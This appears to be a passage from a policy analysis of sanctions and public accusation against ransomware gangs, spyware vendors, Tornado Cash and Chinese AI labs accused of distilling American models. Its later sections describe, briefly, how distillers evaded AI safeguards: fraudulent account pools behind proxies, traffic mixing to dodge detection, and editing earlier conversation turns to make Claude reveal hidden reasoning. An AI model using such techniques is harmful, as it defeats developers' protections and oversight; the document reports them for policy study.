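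Nobody has published income figures for Evil Corp that would test this. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) said in October 2024 that Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a senior member, had made more than 60 versions of LockBit's ransomware and tried to extort at least $100 million, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. That figure doesn't show how much victims paid. The UK sanctioned Ryzhenkov and 15 others that month, nine of whom the United States had listed in 2019, as ITPro's *UK's NCA sanctions members of the 'Evil Corp' gang* reports.

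The NCA dates the decline of Evil Corp's influence to the end of 2019, according to Silicon Republic's *Evil Corp cybercriminals targeted with UK sanctions*. The timing fits the sanctions, but the indictments exposed the same people on the same day.

### Why victims could still pay

A sanctions list can reduce a gang's income only if the people who handle ransoms recognise the gang. *UK’s Ransomware Sanctions* (MacColl, 2025) summarises a workshop that the British think tank RUSI held with 35 specialists, including some who arrange ransom payments. To identify a gang, they look for matches in cryptocurrency addresses, chat accounts, program code and the attackers' phrasing. The results are often inconclusive, and some participants compared the decision to rolling dice.

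One workshop participant's firm refused to make a payment for a client because it suspected that part of the money would go to a sanctioned person. The client found another firm, which paid. When the workshop took place in February 2025, no government had fined anyone for paying a ransom to a sanctioned attacker.

Governments deliberately leave some of this room for evasion. The UK and the United States have listed individual criminals instead of whole ransomware brands, partly because listing a brand would stop all its victims from paying to recover their files. Gangs can exploit this choice by keeping their members anonymous, and affiliates can do so by moving to a brand with no known sanctioned members.

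Listings also tend to come late. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied 29 actions by governments, police and others against ransomware groups between 2019 and March 2024. They tracked the groups' activity through leak sites, where gangs name victims who have not paid. Five of the actions were sanctions, and in four of those the group had already stopped or changed its name. On average, a sanction came 222 days after the group had last been active on its site.

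A late sanction may still stop the same people from profiting under a new name, an effect that can't be observed from leak sites. Participants in the RUSI workshop thought sanctions also discouraged named criminals from travelling abroad to spend their money and made other criminals wary of working with those named.

### LockBit lost its servers first and its anonymity later

LockBit accounted for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to the security company Trend Micro. From 2020 to early 2024 it attacked more than 2,500 organisations and took over $500 million in ransoms (SC Media, *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust*, 2026).

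On 20 February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and police from ten other countries took over LockBit's systems. They seized 34 servers and about 1,000 decryption keys, and arrested two people. Police used LockBit's own leak site to expose its affiliates and to show that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. The US Treasury sanctioned two affiliates the same day. On 7 May the authorities named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and the United States, the UK and Australia sanctioned him.

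Unlike the seizure, the sanctions on Khoroshev created an obvious risk that any payment to LockBit would enrich a sanctioned person, because as operator he takes a fifth of every ransom, whichever affiliate carried out the attack. An affiliate could avoid the problem by leaving LockBit, but Khoroshev could not leave without giving up the brand he used to recruit.

An unknown attacker later gave researchers a view of what remained. In May 2025 someone published a database from the website through which LockBit's affiliates managed their attacks, covering 132 days from December 2024. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, compared it with figures that the NCA had taken from the older system:

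| | Older system, up to February 2024 | New system, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Affiliates who built ransomware | 148 | 54 |
| Affiliates who received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Share of ransomware builders who got paid | 54% | 19% |

Gray and colleagues report a steeper fall, from 54 percent of victims paying to 11.5 percent. But the NCA's 54 percent describes affiliates, while the 11.5 percent describes attacks. LockBit named 1,876 victims in the earlier period, so 80 cannot plausibly be the number of victims who paid. The fall from 54 to 19 percent compares affiliates in both periods, though it still exaggerates the decline somewhat because the newer affiliates had only four months to earn a ransom.

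Ransom payments are a better guide to the seizure's effect. Victims paid about $2.46 million through LockBit's new system, including a single payment of $2.1 million. That is less than $0.6 million a month, about 94 percent below the average of about $10 million a month before the seizure. LockBit's administrator claimed that the breach affected only a minor part of the operation. If so, the true fall was smaller, but payments to other known LockBit addresses also dropped sharply after the seizure.

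### Separating the listing from the seizure

The LockBit figures alone cannot show how much of the fall came from the sanctions. The leaked database begins seven months after the authorities named Khoroshev. The payment-tracking company Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell 79 percent in the second half of 2024, but by then both the seizure and the sanctions had happened. Experts at the RUSI workshop agreed that they could not separate the effects of sanctions from those of police operations and quarrels among the criminals.

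Other gangs offer a rough comparison. Meurs and colleagues record three, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive, whose sites police seized while also making arrests. Sanctions played no part in these actions, and none of the three gangs named another victim afterwards. Police seized AlphV's site without arresting anyone, and the gang named 64 more victims in the following weeks. Evil Corp faced sanctions and indictments but no seizure, and it kept working under other names.

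This suggests that the seizure did most of the immediate damage to LockBit. The sanctions probably made recovery harder, because they gave victims' advisers a legal reason to refuse payment. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because the new LockBit accepted any affiliate who paid $777, and less skilled attackers would have collected fewer ransoms even without sanctions.

Payment rates were falling across the industry as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a Chainalysis finding that 29 percent of victims paid in 2025, down from 63 percent in 2024. About 15 percent of the victims in LockBit's leaked database paid. The industry and LockBit rates are defined differently, but LockBit seems to have done worse than its competitors and worse than it had before.

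Those competitors took over much of its business. Ransomware gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, while total payments fell 8 percent. Chainalysis expects to find more payments, which could erase that fall, but the gangs would still have earned about a third less per victim.

LockBit is still active in 2026, although its income collapsed. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 newly claimed victims in two consecutive weeks of June, and four to ten a week from early August. In August the gang claimed to have breached US Bank, which said it had seen no sign of unauthorised access, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026). These claims may be unreliable because the gang writes them itself, and after the seizure it padded its site with old victims and other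 gangs' material. Meurs and colleagues had classed LockBit as a group that continued after police action because it named 19 victims in the two weeks before their data ended.

### NSO changed owners and kept its product

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone and read its messages without the owner noticing. BIS added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021, along with the Israeli spyware firm Candiru and companies in Russia and Singapore. BIS said NSO had supplied its tools to foreign governments that used them against journalists, activists, officials and others.

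The entry restricted NSO's purchases of American goods and technology. It did not stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus, and NSO's engineers in Israel could keep writing it. The larger effects came through the company's financiers and potential buyers. Later that month the credit-rating agency Moody's cut NSO's rating by two steps and warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt.

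In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology but dropped the idea after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down that August, and the company cut about 100 of its 700 jobs. In 2023 a company linked to co-founder Omri Lavie took control of NSO after a struggle involving its lenders.

NSO was already in trouble before the listing. Its private-equity owner had fallen apart in an internal dispute, an international group of newspapers had published an investigation of Pegasus in July 2021, and WhatsApp had been suing it since 2019. In March 2023, President Biden restricted US agencies' use of commercial spyware that posed security or human-rights risks, which largely closed the American market. The Entity List entry made a weak company harder to finance or sell, but it doesn't explain all of its decline.

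NSO also kept operating after it was added to the Entity List. According to testimony in the WhatsApp case in 2025, it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, yet spent more than $50 million on research in each of those years. A jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the punitive part to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, a direct restriction on its product that the Entity List cannot impose.

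American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control of NSO in late 2025. NSO then named David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. At the start of 2026 NSO was still on the Entity List and trying to enter the American market. Its owners had changed twice in four years, but the listing still applied each time because it named the company, not its shareholders.

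### Intellexa went quiet and came back

Intellexa sells a rival program, Predator, through a group of companies. BIS listed companies from the group in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury went further and put founder Tal Dilian, his colleague Sara Hamou and five companies on the SDN List. It added five more people and another company that September.

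Governments that run Predator need internet servers to infect phones and collect the data. The security company Recorded Future, which tracks these servers, saw many go offline in the spring of 2024. By September it had found new ones, with additional layers between the customers and the phones they targeted. Recorded Future had published details of the old servers days before the March sanctions, so customers had a reason to abandon them regardless of the sanctions.

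In June 2025 Recorded Future reported further activity, including signs of a previously unknown customer in Mozambique, and linked part of the network to a Czech company that was not on the lists. That December, Google attributed to Intellexa 15 previously unknown software flaws that attackers had exploited since 2021. Phone makers fix such flaws when they find them, so a spyware firm has to keep finding or buying new ones. Intellexa's continued supply of new flaws suggests it still had money and suppliers after the sanctions.

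Listing individuals gave some of them a reason to leave Intellexa, or at least to say they had. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou and two others from the SDN List, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the company. Outsiders could not check this. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three others over illegal surveillance with Predator, and they remained free while they appealed. The sanctions may have raised Intellexa's costs considerably, but they did not keep Predator off the market for more than a few months.

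### Tornado Cash had no company to close

Anyone can trace payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, because it publicly records every transfer. Tornado Cash makes payments harder to trace. Many users each deposit the same amount, for example 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a common pool and later withdraw it to new addresses. The more deposits in the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to its depositor.

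The Treasury sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. It listed the program's addresses, the first time it had sanctioned software of this kind. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the program's core, so they could not stop the code from running on Ethereum.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and others, measured what happened next, up to December 2023:

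| Weekly average | Before the listing | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |

Part of the fall came because Tornado Cash became less convenient to use. Its main websites went offline, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked money that had passed through it. Users who knew how to interact with the code directly could still use it. The market value of the token that gives holders votes on the project fell by about 60 percent within days and had not recovered by the end of 2023.

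The pools recovered better than the traffic. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller pools held more ether on average after the listing than before, and concluded that users still regarded the program as viable. But the largest pool, which held most of the money, averaged about 4,300 ether less. The smaller pools together gained about 2,400, so the total fell by about 1,900 ether. The earlier average also includes the months when Tornado Cash was new and its pools were filling up, which lowers that average and makes any later recovery look stronger.

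Most importantly, the fall in use doesn't show how much money laundering the listing prevented. The study could not distinguish lawful users from criminals or Americans from foreigners, and a law-abiding American had more reason to leave than a North Korean hacker. Some criminals may also have moved to other mixers, which the study did not track. Even so, the departures made the remaining users easier to trace, because a pool with fewer users hides each one less well.

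### How the people who run Ethereum reacted

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when it is in a block, a batch of transactions added to the network's record every few seconds. Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks, and operators called proposers choose among them. If every builder had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the program would have been much harder to use, although its code would have remained in place.

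For the first year of the sanctions, block builders did not refuse Tornado Cash transactions. The share of blocks containing them rose, and separate research found that the sanctions delayed them by only seconds. Six users had sued the Treasury, and many builders may have doubted whether the listing was lawful or applied to them.

On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. From then until early December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the study traced to the largest builders went through a single firm, Titan Builder. Tornado Cash kept working, but it depended heavily on Titan, which could also have stopped including its transactions.

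The holdouts do not seem to have acted for money. Fees on blocks with Tornado Cash transactions were 15 to 23 percent lower than on other blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to principle. This matters for enforcement because fines work best on people who weigh them against profit. Most builders needed only a clear legal answer, but a few would probably have carried on whatever the court said.

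### The court ruling and the end of the sanctions

On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the Texas decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign party has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash were not property, because no one could own them, control them or stop others from using them. They acknowledged the government's concern about North Korean hackers but said that only Congress could update the law.

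The ruling did not cover parts of the program that someone could still change, and it did not stop the Treasury from sanctioning people. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List altogether, and in April the Texas court barred the Treasury from enforcing the old listing. Prosecutors also pursued the developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

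The mixer's code would have kept running even if the Treasury had won. A blacklist normally works by persuading suppliers to refuse a customer, but published software doesn't depend on a supplier, because anyone who wants a copy can already have one. The listing could affect only the services around the code, such as websites, exchanges and builders, and it affected them quite strongly. This had the most effect on casual users, who needed those services, and the least on the skilled and determined users who were the main reason for the sanctions.

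Whether a listing can constrain software therefore depends largely on whether the software needs continuing help. LockBit's affiliates could not unlock a victim's files without the administrator, so disabling or discrediting one man damaged them all. Predator needs a steady supply of newly discovered flaws, which sanctions on Intellexa's staff and suppliers could interrupt. The core of Tornado Cash runs without anyone's help, as does a downloaded open-weight model on its owner's computer.

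## What public accusation changes

Public accusation forbids nothing, so its effect depends on whether the target, or anyone the target relies on, cares about it. Nobody can separate the effects of exposing LockBit's administrator from those of sanctioning him, because both happened on the same day. So far, American AI companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of copying their models but have mostly not penalized them for it.

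### Governments accused of human-rights abuses

Most research on public accusation concerns governments. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and tracked criticism by the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Western press. After being criticized, governments often reduced some violations but continued or increased others, including political killing and torture. Hafner-Burton suggested that some governments can hold an election more easily than they can control their police and soldiers, and that some offset a concession on one kind of abuse by committing more of another.

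Later studies found conditions under which criticism works better. Krain (2012), in *J'accuse!*, found that naming the perpetrators made ongoing mass killings less severe. Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, used data on more than 400 human-rights organisations and found that improvement depended on such organisations also working inside the country, or on other governments and groups joining in. Hendrix and Wong (2013), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, found that criticism improved conditions in autocracies but had no effect or made them worse in democracies. They reasoned that people in a democracy already hear about abuses from their own press, so foreign criticism adds little.

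All of these studies share a selection problem with studies of blacklists. Critics pick governments whose conduct is bad and often getting worse, so abuse that continues after the criticism may just continue the earlier trend. The studies also concern states, whereas an AI company has customers and investors who can leave it and a government that may defend it.

### Chinese hacking before and after the 2015 agreement

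Commercial hacking is a closer precedent. In February 2013 Mandiant publicly traced years of theft from American companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit went quiet, but by May Mandiant reported that the hackers were attacking again with altered tools. A year later US prosecutors indicted five of the unit's officers for hacking companies including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. The indictment was little more than a public accusation, since China was never going to hand the men over. Beijing denied the charges and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues.

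In August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

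For *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It found that the monthly number fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in the spring of 2016. But the decline began around the middle of 2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the agreement.

That timing fits the idea that the indictments worked, but changes within China could also explain it. Xi was reorganising the army and running an anti-corruption campaign that made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. Much of the work moved to the civilian Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it thought the remaining attackers had become more selective. Its competitor CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked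 to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after Obama and Xi announced it.

Any restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The following month prosecutors charged two men who allegedly worked with the ministry over a campaign that had continued while the agreement was supposed to be in force. The trade war had started by then, so Beijing also had less to gain from complying. At best, accusation backed by a credible threat of sanctions reduced theft for two or three years. Chinese hacking may well have become rarer and quieter mainly for domestic reasons.

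### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made the year's first accusation on 12 February, when it told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, sending queries through intermediaries that hid their origin. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models the same month.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests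 with unrelated ones to make the distillation harder to spot.

Anthropic complained that competitors had distilled its models covertly, through false accounts and in breach of its terms. It did not object to distillation itself, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Fortune (2026), the accusation reopened an argument about where to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice. Many readers found the complaint hypocritical because American developers had trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it.

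The White House joined the accusations in late April, three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing. Its memorandum, NSTM-4, committed the government to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable for copying their models. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that the memorandum came with no sanctions or Entity List additions, although members of Congress had introduced a bill that would impose them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails.

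Kratsios made a more specific charge on 22 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to train K3.

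On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated Anthropic's accusation against the three companies it had named and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. Anthropic published a second set of accusations that month, against seven companies.

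### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a reply to Kratsios from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Other researchers made a similar objection, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes some who credited K3's technical innovations instead.

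Xia's first date, 1 July, looks wrong, or at least incomplete. Fortune (2026) covered a backlash against Fable 5's restrictions on 11 June, almost five weeks before K3 appeared. The 1 July date may be when overseas users regained access after the American suspension order in June. Moonshot also would not have needed to build the whole model from Fable's answers. It could have spent months on the main training run and added the answers in the last stage, when developers tune a model on examples of good work. Five weeks is tight for that but not absurd.

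The government's case is also weak. The September advisory repeats that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3, but gives no date, number of exchanges or technical evidence for that claim. It says only that Moonshot's wider campaign against American models began by mid-2025. Anthropic, the supposed victim, attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but the Moonshot traffic it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, the line of models below Fable. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and it attributes the attempts on Fable that it describes to Z.ai.

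A defence lawyer could challenge other details in the advisory. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not release until August and September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they don't say so. They also accuse Moonshot of exploiting models including GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use.

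Anthropic's evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale is much stronger than the government's claim that K3 came from Fable. Kratsios made the weaker claim his main accusation, so Moonshot could answer it easily and avoid the rest.

### What the accused companies did next

All three companies that Anthropic named in February appear again in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report:

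| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No count; ran a proxy service through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
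| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The higher counts may reflect better detection rather than more copying. Anthropic improved its detection between the two reports, partly by tracing whole networks of accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning accounts one at a time. If it had caught a tenth of the traffic before February and half of it by July, its count would have risen fivefold even if the companies had changed nothing.

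Better detection is very unlikely to explain DeepSeek's increase. Its count rose about 80-fold, so better detection could account for the whole increase only if Anthropic had previously missed about 99 percent of DeepSeek's traffic. The September figure also covers just two weeks. Moonshot's count rose about sevenfold, which better detection could explain if Anthropic had previously caught less than 15 percent of Moonshot's traffic. DeepSeek almost certainly used Claude more after the accusation, and Moonshot probably did.

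Growth in the named companies' use of Claude after Anthropic's February accusation does not necessarily mean the accusation failed. Claude became more capable over those months, and a programming agent can send many requests for a single task, so its use would have grown anyway. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which adds traffic beyond what they collected for training. Anthropic has published no earlier counts for Alibaba, Z.ai or Xiaomi, which it did not name in February, so nobody can say whether the named companies' traffic grew more slowly than theirs.

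The accusation did not stop any of the three companies, and whether it slowed them is unknown. Wildeford and Bearman had warned in March, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, that detection without consequences invites escalation. The September counts are consistent with that warning, but also with the companies having ignored the accusation.

Technical defences evidently did change what the companies did, but much of the effect was to send them to a different American model. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models were less well protected. Moonshot reportedly turned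 to Google's and Meta's models for a similar reason.

The alleged methods were also well hidden. MiniMax's shell company doesn't disclose its owner, and it sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect users' conversations for training. Anthropic doesn't say when the service started, so it is unclear whether MiniMax set it up in response to the February accusation. Still, if getting caught brings only embarrassment, a company has a reason to hide better rather than stop.

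### Customers and investors

Moonshot's customers mostly seem not to have minded the February accusation. In mid-July Fortune (2026) reported that the American coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave simpler work to Kimi K2.6. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $50 for Fable, so a customer who doesn't care how Moonshot trained the model can save 70 percent on output.

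Investors were also undeterred. In May, three months after Anthropic's accusation, Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which had little reason to punish it for distilling American models. Anthropic soon accused Alibaba of doing the same on a larger scale.

The September accusations could do more damage because secretly forwarding requests harms the customers who sent them, whereas distillation harms Anthropic. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from a surveillance archive to find out whether a man under watch was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded the work of engineers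 building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and material that exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

Beijing tolerates the copying of American models, but it is unlikely to want Chinese police and military data to reach an American company. If the allegations are true, Chinese state customers have a much stronger reason than Cursor or DoorDash to demand changes. No reaction from them is publicly known, and any complaint would probably be private.

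### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government gave its first direct reply in July. According to the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that companies in both countries routinely do it. The two positions are in tension, though not strictly contradictory.

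On 9 September the ministry called the new accusations groundless and said that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

The ministry is right that Americans use Chinese models in this way. For example, the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this openly, without false accounts.

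The ministry's position makes a repeat of the 2015 agreement harder. China had always denied stealing trade secrets for its companies, so in 2015 Xi could promise not to do it without admitting anything. But the ministry now defends distillation as normal. It might be easier to agree on a narrower rule against stolen payment cards and fake identities, which no government openly defends. Both governments have said they will hold talks on AI, and the ministry says it is willing to discuss the issue there.

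### The accusers' own defences

Accusations can also change how the accusers behave. By early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that a pattern one company spots can help the others. That cooperation could matter more than any embarrassment in Beijing, because when one developer strengthens its defences alone, a distiller can move to another company's model, as Z.ai did when it switched from Fable.

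Anthropic has also changed its products. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the full text is more valuable for training. When the company sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, which copiers had done to make Claude reveal its full reasoning.

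Toner (2026), who heads CSET, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that defences against distillation will probably also flag legitimate work and put barriers in front of ordinary customers. She thinks the evidence of distillation is strong but doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely. If she is right, an American company could lose more customers by guarding against copying than it would keep by preventing it.

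The September advisory recommends subtly degrading the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them, which is a particularly risky defence. A copier that can't tell good answers from bad ones may ruin its own training data, but so might an honest researcher flagged by mistake. Anthropic had already been criticised in June for a similar practice, quietly downgrading some customer requests to Fable 5, and had to change course.

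## Whether to blacklist companies that copy models

As of early December 2026, BIS is not known to have put any company on the Entity List for copying a model. But two of the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September, Z.ai and SenseTime, were already listed for other reasons, which provides some evidence of how blacklisted companies behave. By Anthropic's counts, Z.ai averaged about 200,000 exchanges a day with Claude over 17 days in June and July, some seventeen months after BIS listed it. Moonshot, which is not listed, averaged about 250,000 a day from May to July. The two companies therefore appear to have used Claude on about the same scale, although the periods differ and Anthropic may have caught a larger share of one company's traffic than of the other's.

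An official thinking of listing Moonshot therefore needs to know what a listing would take away from it, as well as whether it copied.

### Tying the traffic to a company

Anthropic described in February how it linked accounts to companies. DeepSeek's accounts sent matching patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and data attached to the requests led to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the timing of its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's records.

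Shared accounts make it harder to identify which company copied a model. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because one reseller can serve several companies. An investigator who attributed the whole pool of accounts to Alibaba, the biggest user, would blame it for some of its competitors' copying.

The allegation that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Anthropic should be easier to prove. An investigator could send Kimi a few dozen unusual questions and ask Anthropic to look for them in its logs. If the questions kept turning up there, Moonshot would struggle to explain why.

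Normally only the accused company knows what it did with the model's answers. SenseTime may be an exception because, according to Anthropic, it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of the evidence ended up in Anthropic's logs.

| What officials may need to show | Typical evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collected answers in bulk | Repetitive requests from many coordinated accounts | The AI company |
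| A particular company was behind it | Payment methods, request data, staff profiles, timing | The AI company, its competitors, intelligence agencies |
| The answers went into a model | Training records | Usually only the accused |
| The company's leaders knew | Internal messages | The accused, perhaps intelligence agencies |

An Entity List entry needs only the top two rows. BIS needs only reasonable cause, so it would not have to prove that Claude's answers improved Kimi. Anthropic's evidence on Moonshot probably meets that standard, and BIS could leave out the weaker claim about Fable.

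The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 has a stricter requirement, because it applies only to the theft of trade secrets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that the government consider using the act, but concedes that treating a model's extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. The president did not make the first designations under the act until 24 February 2026.

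A model's answers are hard to claim as trade secrets because AI companies sell them to anyone who pays. Claude's full reasoning is a better candidate, because Anthropic hides it from customers and copiers had to trick the model into revealing it. A case based on the reasoning alone would be narrower than the accusations so far, but probably easier to defend.

Much of the evidence that a company copied a model comes from a competitor. The accused usually cannot examine it, since BIS does not publish the record behind a listing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written by an advocate of sanctions at the Law Reform Institute, acknowledges that these records often include classified intelligence and that the public evidence doesn't show how much any particular Chinese lab depends on distillation. BIS could rely less on the accuser's account by having technical staff check a sample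 of the accuser's logs before the committee votes.

### What a listing would take from Moonshot

Moonshot already faces the country-wide chip rules, the remote-access rule and Anthropic's own refusal to sell to it. A listing matters only for what these leave open:

| What Moonshot wants | Already denied? | What the Entity List would add | What the SDN List would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips | Yes | Nothing | Almost nothing |
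| H200-class chips | Needs a licence, reviewed case by case | Presumption of denial | A near-total bar |
| Ordinary servers and software under US export rules | Mostly not | Licence, usually refused | A bar on US sellers |
| Processors rented abroad | Large amounts, since November | No legal bar, but nervous landlords | Trouble paying in dollars |
| Processors rented inside the United States | Apparently not by the November rule, which applies to exporters | No clear bar | A bar |
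| Claude | Yes, by Anthropic's terms | Nothing | Legal penalties for selling to it |
| American customers | No | A licence for sending it unpublished code | A bar |
| American investors | In part | Nothing | A bar |
| Customers elsewhere | No | Nothing | Still mostly legal, but banks may refuse payments |

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have little effect. It would make H200s harder to buy, but Beijing has been blocking most of those purchases anyway. Moonshot would also lose a legal source of American servers and components, but it rents most of its computing power and could ask the companies it rents from to buy them.

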